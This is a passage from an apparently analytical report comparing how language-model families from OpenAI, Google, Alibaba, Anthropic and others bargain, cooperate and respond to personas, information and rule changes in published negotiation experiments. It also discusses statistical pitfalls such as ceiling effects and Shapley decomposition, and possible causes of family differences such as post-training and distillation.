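Cross-play averages can mislead too. Gemini's 66.7% is the average of 54.3% from GPT-5.2 and 79.0% from Qwen3-Max. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max did better than Gemini against each seller, but its average was lower, at 60%. Cross-play leaves out a model's negotiations with itself, so Qwen's average excluded the soft Qwen seller that raised Gemini's.

Averaging each pair's results over buying and selling avoids this problem. By this measure, Gemini was the strongest of the three, taking 56% against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen3-Max. GPT-5.2 took 54% against Qwen3-Max.

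Liang and Xu express each of these advantages as a swing, the change in the buyer's share when two models swap roles. The buyer took 79.0% when Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini and 61.2% when Gemini sold to Qwen3-Max, a swing of 17.8 points. The swing was 11.3 points for Gemini and GPT-5.2, and 7.3 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max.

The models' offers may explain these results. Gemini's first offers typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned more about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to respond with its cost plus a margin, and it settled in about 2.3 rounds. When Qwen3-Max was the buyer, the other two models held out for more than four rounds. Gemini's play was also the furthest from the theoretical equilibrium, so playing close to the equilibrium is not the same as bargaining well against real opponents.

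Bergemann and colleagues' tournament has a similar case. o3 took 32% of the surplus when buying from a copy of itself but averaged 47% as a buyer across all its opponents, because its own copies were the toughest sellers it met.

The third block compares two tiers of one family, the flagship GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer took 35.2% when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when the roles were reversed, a difference of 17 points. GPT-5.2 therefore did better in both roles. As a seller, it earned $931 per deal, against $680 for GPT-5-mini, and held out for longer. The difference between tiers of OpenAI's models can thus matter as much as the largest difference between the three flagships.

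Liang and Xu conclude that a model's developer can outweigh its capability, citing Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller. But the cross-play block contains only flagships, so Qwen3-Max lost only to other flagships. A better test would pair it with a lower-tier model such as GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash. The claim would have direct support if the lower-tier model won when results from both roles were combined.

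Mixing developers did not lower the deal rate. All 1,440 negotiations between the flagships ended in agreement, as did all the flagships' self-play negotiations. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found lower deal rates between models from different families, but such a difference cannot show up in a game where nearly every negotiation ends in agreement.

### What the figures for patience mean

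Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how the models split the surplus. This does not mean that patience determines 90% of the split or matters more than the developer.

The figure comes from a *Shapley decomposition*, a way of dividing credit among several factors. It starts from *R*², the fraction of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. Adding a factor to the model usually raises *R*², but the increase can depend on which factors are already there. The Shapley method therefore adds the factors in every possible order and averages the increases:

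credit for a factor = average, over all orders, of (*R*² just after adding it − *R*² just before)

Suppose patience alone gives an *R*² of 0.10, tier alone gives 0.04 and both together give 0.12. Patience adds 0.10 if it is entered first and 0.08 if it is entered second, so its credit is the average, 0.09. Tier adds 0.04 if entered first and 0.02 if entered second, so its credit is 0.03. The two credits add up to the joint *R*² of 0.12.

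Liang and Xu applied this to four factors, using the 1,998 self-play deals that lost neither side money.

| Factor | Credit for efficiency | Credit for the buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | 0.047 (66% of total) | 0.013 (8%) |
| Patience | 0.005 (7%) | 0.138 (90%) |
| High or low demand | 0.019 (27%) | 0.003 (2%) |
| Who opens | 0.000 (0%) | 0.000 (0%) |
| Total *R*² | 0.071 | 0.154 |

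The four factors together account for only 15.4% of the variation in the split. Patience accounts for 90% of that, or 13.8% of all the variation. Tier accounts for 66% of the explained variation in efficiency but less than 5% of the total. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, warn that a factor can look important in a Shapley analysis even when the model fits poorly. They recommend comparing each factor's contribution with the best possible fit, which for *R*² is 1.

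The developer was not one of the four factors, so any variation it causes is part of the unexplained 85%, along with chance and differences between individual models. The table therefore can't show whether patience matters more than the developer. The averages range from 40% to 70% across developers and from 40% to 71% across the four patience settings. The developer would probably have accounted for a large share of the explained variation if the analysis had included it.

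The effect attributed to patience also depends on the settings the researchers chose. A discount factor of 0.4 makes a deal lose 60% of its value with each round of delay. If patience had varied only between 0.8 and 0.9, it would probably have explained much less, even with the same models.

A firm can still use patience strategically, because the discount factor in the prompt need not match the firm's real one. Liang and Xu tested this for a firm whose real factor was 0.9, with both agents seeing the factor in the prompt. Sellers earned the most on average when the prompt stated the true factor, and this held for all nine models. For buyers, it held only for GPT-5.2 and the three Gemini models. With the other two OpenAI models and the three Alibaba models, buyers earned more when the prompt made them look less patient than they were.

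The gain reached 278 units of profit per negotiation for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers picked the best setting and measured its advantage on the same negotiations, which tends to exaggerate the gain. Even so, the same advice worked for sellers in every model family tested, while the advice that worked for buyers depended on the model.

### What the design leaves open

The experiment covered only three developers, too few to show how much model families differ in general, and it did not include Claude, Llama or Grok. Each developer had only one model in the cross-play block, so Gemini 3 Flash never played another developer's model. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage may therefore be shared across Google's family or specific to Pro.

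The prompts may also have influenced the splits. The buyer's instructions included a section headed "your private advantage", and the seller's included one headed "your information disadvantage". A model influenced by these labels might concede more easily as a seller, so Alibaba's results could partly reflect how its models responded to the headings. Running the game again with neutral headings would test this. Liang and Xu describe the shares as behaviour under a common prompt, not as a fixed bias in each model.

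The exact version of Qwen3-Max may also matter. Liang and Xu class it as a reasoning model but found it showed little of its reasoning. Alibaba released a separate reasoning version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Song, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*), and the two might differ in how softly they sell. Alibaba launched a newer flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Liang and Xu expect specific shares and rankings to change with new releases, but expect high efficiency, slow agreement and some difference between developers to persist.

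The experiment does not identify what caused the differences between families. If human feedback, which developers commonly use in post-training, made models generous to buyers, all three families should favour buyers, but they don't. The differences could still come from each company's choice of feedback, training data or safety training. To find out, researchers would need to give copies of one pretrained model different post-training and have them play the same game.

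## Whether the same intervention works in every family

In Liang and Xu's experiment, removing written messages helped buyers with two OpenAI models and hurt them with two Google models. Anyone who recommends a method needs to know how often a change's effect depends on the model in this way. The table below uses invented data to show the deal rate before and after three changes to a haggling game.

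| Change | Family A | Family B | Family C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a deadline | 70% → 80% | 60% → 70% | 75% → 85% | Same effect everywhere |
| Show both sides a price guide | 70% → 90% | 60% → 65% | 75% → 80% | Same direction, different sizes |
| Give the buyer a polite persona | 70% → 80% | 60% → 50% | 75% → 76% | Reversal |

A firm could announce a deadline with any of these families and expect about 10 more deals per 100 negotiations. The price guide is also worth using with all three, but a firm that relied on the result from family A would expect far too much from the other two. The polite persona helps family A and harms family B, so a firm that adopted it for family B based on a study of family A alone would get worse results.

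Some apparent interactions only reflect how much room each model had to improve. A family that already closes 97% of its negotiations can't gain 10 points from a deadline. This is a *ceiling effect*, and a *floor effect* is the same thing at the bottom of the scale. One way to allow for a ceiling is to calculate how much of the available room a method used:

share of room used = (after − before) / (100 − before)

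A rise from 97% to 99% closes two-thirds of the gap to 100%, while a rise from 70% to 80% closes one-third. A ceiling can hide a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so a family whose score clearly falls is a real exception. Small falls may still be due to chance, and the section on analysing results gives the statistical test for an interaction.

### Emotional personas

In *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026), five models haggled over 350 real products, from groceries to houses, each against a copy of itself. The prompt assigned each agent one of six emotional states, including neutral, gave a short instruction for that state and told the agent to show the emotion throughout. For anger, the instruction was to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts.

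In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that respected their limits could reach a deal rate of at most 50%. The table gives deal rates for four buyer emotions, and the discount from the retail price that neutral and surprised buyers got.

| Model | Neutral | Happy | Angry | Surprised | Discount, neutral → surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.8% | 24.1% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% → 9.1% |
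| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5% | 27.1% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 12.7% → 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8% | 28.2% | 0.2% | 17.2% | 10.8% → 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 14.6% | 7.5% → 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7% | 34.5% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 9.4% → 24.1% |

Happy buyers closed more deals with every model, but the gain ranged from 5 percentage points for Gemini to 27 for DeepSeek. The 50% maximum doesn't explain that range, because DeepSeek's gain was 63% of the largest gain possible under it and Gemini's was only 20%.

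Anger brought every model's deal rate below 1%. The rate fell most for Gemini, by 23 points, and least for DeepSeek, by 7, but only because Gemini's rate was higher to begin with. Given this floor effect, the difference doesn't show that anger affects Gemini three times as strongly as DeepSeek.

Surprised buyers got much bigger discounts than neutral ones with GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1, but smaller discounts with the other three models. The effect went in opposite directions for the two OpenAI models, so the developer can't explain the split. The discount is calculated only from completed deals, and emotion changes which negotiations succeed, so differences in the mix of products sold may explain part of the split.

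Luca and colleagues conclude that the effects of emotion vary in size across models but agree in direction. For deal rates, the direction agrees under happiness, anger, fear and sadness, but not under surprise. The surprise instruction told the agent to seek clarification when something unexpected happened but didn't say what to do next, so different models may have done different things.

### Reasoning before answering

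Users can often switch a model's reasoning on or off. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues compared the two settings in three self-play games, each run in English, German and Italian. The players divide items they value differently, rearrange objects until two hidden grids match, or choose what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects both how often the players finish within the rules and how good their result is.

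| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

Llama had no setting for turning reasoning on or off, so the researchers compared it with a version trained further on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. That training may have damaged other abilities, such as following the format of a game, which could explain why Llama's result appears to be reversed. The two Qwen3 results also come from separately trained versions, so the gain of 56 points may not be due to reasoning alone. The four cleaner comparisons all show a gain, both on average and in each of the three languages.

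GPT-5 and Claude have similar averages, but which model gained more from reasoning depended on the game. In the English version of the item-division game, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32.3 to 87.9 and Claude's only from 90.1 to 94.4. In the balloon game, GPT-5 went from 80.1 to 98.0 and Claude from 26.2 to 83.8. A researcher who used only one of these games would think that reasoning matters far more for OpenAI's models or far more for Anthropic's, depending on the game.

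Most of this difference is a ceiling effect. GPT-5 made 82% of the improvement still possible in the item-division game and 90% in the balloon game, compared with 43% and 78% for Claude. By this measure GPT-5 benefited more in both games, though Claude's 43% in the item-division game is only 4 points, because it had little room to improve.

Nemotron's small gain is harder to explain. About 54% of its sampled reasoning repeated the same step at least three times, which could have wasted the extra effort. But so did 60% of Qwen3's, and Qwen3 still scored well.

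### Information about the other side

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market. The study kept the rules and instructions fixed and changed only what each agent knew about the others. Agents with *coarse* information learned rankings or whether a profitable deal existed, while agents with *full* information also learned everyone's exact values and costs.

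One of the markets was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint between their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and a seller's cost is 30. If the buyer bids 60 and the seller asks 45, they trade and share a gain of 50. If each knows the other's value or cost and tries to take most of the gain, the buyer might bid 40 and the seller might ask 70, so they don't trade and they lose the whole gain.

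Full information reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. The table gives the share of possible gains that seven of them achieved in the auction and in a market where two agents swap resources. Entries of "fell" or "rose" give only the direction of the change from coarse to full information.

| Model | Auction, coarse → full | Resource swap, coarse → full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% → 91.0% | 97.2% → 88.4% |
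| GPT-6 Sol | Fell | 97.7% → 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Fell | 68.9% → 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% → 64.1% | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% → 92.0% | 72.1% → 85.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% → 62.1% | Fell |
| Grok 4.3 | Fell | Rose |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's auction result also fell, from 97% to 78%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, but it also did worse in the markets where each trade was worth the most. When Erdogan and colleagues mixed four of the models, all six pairings did worse with full information, including those with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

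The cause was also similar across families. With full information, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers bid less in nine. The software still matched the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer met the sellers' asking prices. The loss varied widely, even within one family. It was 30 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2 for Claude Sonnet 5.

In the resource swap, full information had opposite effects on models from the same developer. It hurt GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but helped GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. Among the models with exact figures, those that started at about 97% lost 7 to 9 points, and those that started at about 70% gained 10 to 14. The better models did not gain because they had little room to improve, but this does not explain why they got worse.

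One likely reason is that exact values help agents both to find good trades and to demand a bigger share of the gains. If a model already finds the best trade, exact values only help it demand more. In one group of markets, GPT-6 Sol's counteroffers that raised its own gain but reduced the total gain rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers, but its gains from finding better trades outweighed the loss.

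Results from a harder version of the game support this account. With ten resources instead of two, full information helped nine models and made little difference to GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1, which had lost 9 points in the simple game, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. How hard a game is for a particular model therefore seems to matter more here than who developed the model. The harder markets also offered different opportunities to exploit the other side, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

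In price haggling, whether full information helped depended on what the researchers measured. They scored each negotiation as 4 × buyer's share × seller's share, which gives 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a 90–10 split and 0 for no deal. With six messages per negotiation, full information raised this score for seven models and lowered it for three. Grok 4.7's deal rate rose from 80% to 100%, which is a success if only closing deals matters, but its score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 because the agent that made the first offer took nearly everything.

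In the car-sale experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, buyers in two model families oddly did better when the seller was told what the buyer wanted most. On a scale from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal), the buyer's result rose by 0.069 with Qwen3-235B and by 0.070 with DeepSeek-R1. Sellers in both families tended to use the information to please the buyer without getting enough in return.

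Informing the buyer instead raised the buyer's result by 0.016 with Qwen3 and lowered it by 0.013 with DeepSeek. Each change is smaller than its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so the opposite directions may be due to chance and there may be no effect in either family.

### Telling a model that its counterpart is similar

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players always make the same choice, a player that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%, and asked each model for its move ten times at every similarity level.

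Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. Suppose a model treats the similarity score *s* as the chance that the other player will make the same choice. If it assumes that the other player will defect the rest of the time, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better above 50% similarity. If it assumes that the other player will make the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*) on average, so cooperation is better only above 75%.

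Both assumptions appear in the models' written reasoning, though the first is much more common. Six models from five developers always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. They were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 27B.

The other three models behaved differently:

- *GPT-5.4 mini* defected at every level. Its reasoning tended to treat the other player's choice as something it could not affect, so it fell back on defection.
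- *GPT-4o* mixed the two moves at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.
- *Claude Haiku 4.5* cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but not at all at the highest levels.

A ceiling effect can't explain GPT-5.4 mini's result, because the model had as much room to increase its cooperation as the six models that switched. A small change to the prompt, naming a test that the score supposedly came from, removed the drop that had seemed peculiar to Claude. Claude's cooperation then rose with similarity and was generally high from 60% upwards.

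Gemini and Claude also cooperated more when the prompt said that the similarity score came from a meaningless source, a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. For these models, the score therefore worked at least partly as persuasive wording rather than as evidence about the other player.

### Changes to the rules

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied societies of twelve agents, all running on the same model. In each round, half of the agents decided how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received double that amount. The richest six survived to the next generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In a second version, an agent could also punish its partner by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice that amount of the partner's resources.

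The option to punish made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's societies richer and Gemini 1.5 Flash's much poorer, and barely changed GPT-4o's. Gemini's societies became poorer because their agents punished in 14% of encounters and destroyed resources each time. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.7% of encounters. They had accumulated little even without punishment, so they may have had too little to lose for any harm to show.

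Claude's gain is less certain. Its agents used punishment in only about one encounter in 1,700, so the gain would have to come mainly from the threat of it. The gain could also be chance, because Vallinder and Hughes ran each version only five times. Without punishment, two of Claude's five societies never learned to cooperate. Those two had started with slightly smaller donations, so a few societies that happened to start more generously could have raised the average in the version with punishment. The study shows that punishment can badly harm one model's societies, but it is weaker evidence that punishment helps Claude's.

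Other rule changes are harder for a model to misuse. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 points to that player. The defector now gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so any model that understands the contract and tries to maximize its points should cooperate.

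*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and three other rule changes on six models in four games. All the modern models defected in the original one-round games. Contracts and mediation worked best. In mediation, players can let a neutral party choose their moves under a published plan. Playing repeatedly against the same partner helped much less when the partners were different models.

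These results average over matches between all six models, and an average can rise even if one model does not follow the new rule. The Gemini 3 models did best overall, so some differences between models remained.

### Do rules and information carry over better than wording?

It would be reasonable to expect changes to rules and facts to work more consistently across families than personas do. Rules and facts change the best move, while the effect of a persona depends on how each developer trained its models to respond to tone. The table compares the changes whose results are reported separately for each model. It includes two from earlier sections and a template that Cosentino and colleagues used to make agents plan a trade before each offer.

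| Change | Kind | How consistent was the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in prisoner's dilemma moves | Rules | More aggressive takeovers with all six models |
| Option to punish | Rules | One model up, one down, one about the same |
| No written messages | Rules | Buyers better off with two models, worse off with two, no clear change with five |
| Exact values in an auction | Information | Gains fell with nine of ten models |
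| Exact values in a resource swap | Information | Direction differed within three families |
| Seller knows the buyer's priorities | Information | Buyer better off with both models |
| Similarity score | Information | Six of nine switched from defecting to cooperating |
| Happy or angry buyer | Persona | Same direction with all five models |
| Surprised buyer | Persona | Bigger discounts with two models, smaller with three |
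| Template for proposing trades | Wording | No clear gain in efficiency with either model |
| Reasoning switched on | Setting | Average scores rose in all four clean comparisons |

The results don't support the hypothesis, but the evidence is too thin to reject it. Some changes of each kind carried over between model families and others did not, and the happy and angry personas were among the most consistent. The persona results come from one study of older models, and the punishment results come from one model per developer. A fair comparison would need to apply a rule change, an information change and a persona to the same models in the same game, and no study did this.

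How much a change leaves the model to decide may be a better guide to whether it works in every family. Random errors affect every strategy directly, and an angry persona leaves little doubt about how to answer a low offer. The option to punish and the instruction to act surprised both leave the model to decide what to do, and their effects varied. Giving agents exact values in an auction is a partial counterexample, because they could have ignored the values, yet nearly all the models demanded more. This idea comes from the same results it explains, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

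Few of the reversals divide models by developer. Surprise had opposite effects on two OpenAI models. In the resource swap, full information had opposite effects on two models from the same developer, and this was true for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI models that Shah and colleagues tested also responded differently to the same changes. A firm that moves to another model from the same developer therefore has nearly as much reason to repeat its tests as one that changes developer.

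## Why families differ, and when the family is the wrong unit

A developer chooses its models' training text, the behaviour it rewards, the requests they should refuse and their default settings. Each of these choices could give the developer's models something in common. But developers also change these choices between releases and copy each other, so two models with the same brand may be less alike than their names suggest.

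### Four possible causes

The first possible reason families differ is the text their models learn from in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether models get their cognitive biases, meaning choices that depart from logic, from pretraining or from later training. The researchers trained different pretrained models on each other's instruction examples. A bias that comes from the examples should appear in every model trained on them, while one that comes from pretraining should stay with the pretrained model whichever examples it is trained on. The paper concludes that the biases originate in pretraining and that later training modifies them.

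In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found a similar split between the effects of pretraining and post-training in a simpler task. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of the answers were "oak". Some open models have published checkpoints from each stage of training, which show when such favourites appear. In a choice among about six common answers, the pretrained models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. One of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the favourite as its answer 23% of the time before post-training and 54% after training to imitate worked examples, with little change in later stages.

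Developers' pretraining data overlap heavily, so pretraining may explain why models agree better than why they differ. Post-training is the stronger candidate for differences. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same original pretraining run, yet their most frequent answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Parikh scores each model by how unusual its answers are:

surprisal = average of −log₂(share of other models' answers that match)

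If a quarter of the other models' answers are "oak", saying "oak" scores 2 bits, and each additional bit means the answer is half as common. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of all 105 models. Much of the gap arises because V3.2 varies its answers more. At the lowest temperature setting, which reduces this variation, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03.

Model families also differ in how safety tuning shapes their internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family from the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusing a request. The pattern persisted after further training and merging with other models, and unrelated families had dissimilar patterns. Safety tuning could plausibly affect whether a model bluffs in a negotiation or falls for a prompt injection, but the internal pattern doesn't show how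 the model bargains.

The last possible explanation is the default reasoning setting. Of the 25 models on which Parikh could switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, and the average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A study that leaves every model on its defaults therefore compares settings as well as models. Requesting identical settings doesn't always solve this, because 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, did not apply a requested temperature of zero.

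### One pretrained model, three ways of bargaining

Bergemann and colleagues tested post-training more directly by training their own negotiators. They took the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and trained each in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, a model negotiated over the same item eight times, and the training reinforced its behaviour in the attempts that scored above that item's average.

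The score for each attempt was

reward = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Consistency means not accepting or proposing a deal worse than one already rejected. The surplus share is 0 if there is no deal.

After each stage, the models negotiated with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, which they had not met in training. The table shows some of the results.

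| Measure | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Surplus share, 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Deal rate, 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in all eight combinations of model size, role and opponent, roughly doubling it in most. It lowered the deal rate in six of them. The exception was the 8B buyer, which closed only 53.5% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 before imitation and about 70% after, perhaps because it had learned to negotiate coherently. Reinforcement learning then returned surplus shares to about their levels before imitation.

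Imitation training made the 14B seller tougher, but it probably earned less overall. Before training, it reached a deal in 97.3% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% of the surplus available across all negotiations. After imitation, the deal rate was 49.3% and sellers took at most 68% of the surplus in any price range, which is no more than 34% of the surplus available. Reinforcement learning raised that share to about 40%.

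Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. A model earns no surplus reward for walking away or for accepting a deal at a loss, but it earns some for any profitable deal, so training favours closing deals. This explanation fits the 14B seller, whose earnings rose when it became less demanding. It also fits the 8B seller's behaviour on items where no price could benefit both sides. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4% of these cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

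The reward explains the 8B buyer less well. After imitation, the buyer closed deals in about 70% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and took 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, or about 28% of the surplus available across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal was 20.4%, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every deal. A reward that includes the surplus share should have discouraged this change, so something else about the training probably contributed.

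Imitation raised the 8B seller's share against o3-mini from 24.8% to 64.8%. That 40-point increase is larger than the 30-point gap between the averages for OpenAI's and Alibaba's models in Liang and Xu's experiment. Post-training one pretrained model can therefore produce differences as large as those between families. However, commercial developers don't train their models mainly to haggle, and the imitation result doesn't establish what caused the differences between their products.

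### What makes competitors' models alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but even unrelated test-takers would probably agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

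Comparing pairs of models is more informative. On Helm, coming from the same company raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 14. Family mattered more on a second leaderboard, which covered 349 open models. There, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8, while the same advantage in accuracy added 5. At least on Helm, then, the best models tend to make the same mistakes regardless of who built them.

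Models from different families also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a forecasting crowd.

The evidence from open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and reported that different families often wrote very similar responses. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, and that answers to the same prompt will look alike whoever writes them. Parikh avoids this problem by counting exact words and comparing the models with people. Across 20 categories, the most popular answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Changing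 models still adds some variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured a similarity of 0.857 between repeated answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

One reason for the similarity is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) lists projects that built large training sets from a reasoning model's answers, including some at NVIDIA, Alibaba and Tencent. The instruction data for Dream-7B, an open model, included responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) still detected the influence of both in four models made by training Dream-7B further.

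Developers don't always disclose distillation, but it may be possible to detect. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how much more probable each possible teacher's text has become:

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the later version

The loss is low when a model predicts a text well, so the teacher with the highest score is the most likely source. Rawat and colleagues applied this to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with its preview version as the earlier model, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest. DeepSeek had released R1 between the two QwQ releases. Rawat and colleagues call this result preliminary, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from each other.

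Shared benchmarks may also make models more alike, since developers that compete on the same tests have a reason to train for the same skills. This could explain why the most accurate models make similar mistakes, but so could overlapping training data, and Kim and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations.

Models that give similar answers may still bargain differently. All three flagships in Liang and Xu's experiment avoided irrational deals and created nearly all the available surplus, yet in self-play their buyers' share of it ranged from 38% to 91%. Some differences may appear only when models interact. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had seven models plan a project in a group chat and coded their messages for five behaviours, such as taking the lead or agreeing with others. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 64.3% of messages in the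 group, but in only 4.2% when each model worked alone. This is partly inevitable, because a model working alone has nobody to agree with. But discussion of technical design also fell, from 39% in the group to 4% alone. A one-question test could therefore miss a family effect that appears in a negotiation.

### How much the family predicts

If the family is a useful category, models in the same family should resemble each other more than unrelated models do. As a rough check, the table uses Liang and Xu's nine self-play results to show the average gap between two models, in percentage points.

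| What the two models share | Gap in buyer's surplus share | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 12 | 5.2 |
| Capability tier only | 20 | 4.6 |
| Neither | 20 | 6.3 |

The gap in how two models split the surplus is over 40% smaller when they share a developer, even with Alibaba's wide spread across tiers. Developer is much less useful for predicting efficiency, which tier predicts slightly better, though tier does not help predict the split. With only nine models, the exact sizes of these gaps deserve little weight, but they show that the best category can differ between two outcomes of the same negotiation.

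In PieArena, a model's family predicts very little about its arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues found that Grok 3 calculated the value of a contract correctly 15.3% of the time and Grok 4 93.5%. Reasoning explains this gap better than generation does, because Grok 3 Mini, which is smaller than Grok 3 and from the same generation, scored 80.6% and, unlike Grok 3, is a reasoning model. Reasoning ability isn't a complete explanation, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason but scored 12.0%, perhaps because it ran with reasoning switched off.

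Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four experiments on how political cues change people's opinions, using one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five developers. They correlated each model's average responses with people's. In an experiment on politicised science, the correlation was 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and −0.02 for its o3-mini. In another, on party polarisation, it was −0.26 for GPT-4o mini and 0.25 for o3-mini. Alibaba's two models were much closer to each other, at 0.31 and 0.28 on politicised science and 0.20 and 0.25 on energy policy. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the OpenAI models may differ less than the figures suggest.

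Models do resemble others in their family. Parikh compared which unusual answers each model gave and found that 56 of 93 models were closest to a model from their own family. The other 37 were closest to a model from a different family. General tendencies, such as how often a model avoids the popular answer, would produce about 43 same-family matches.

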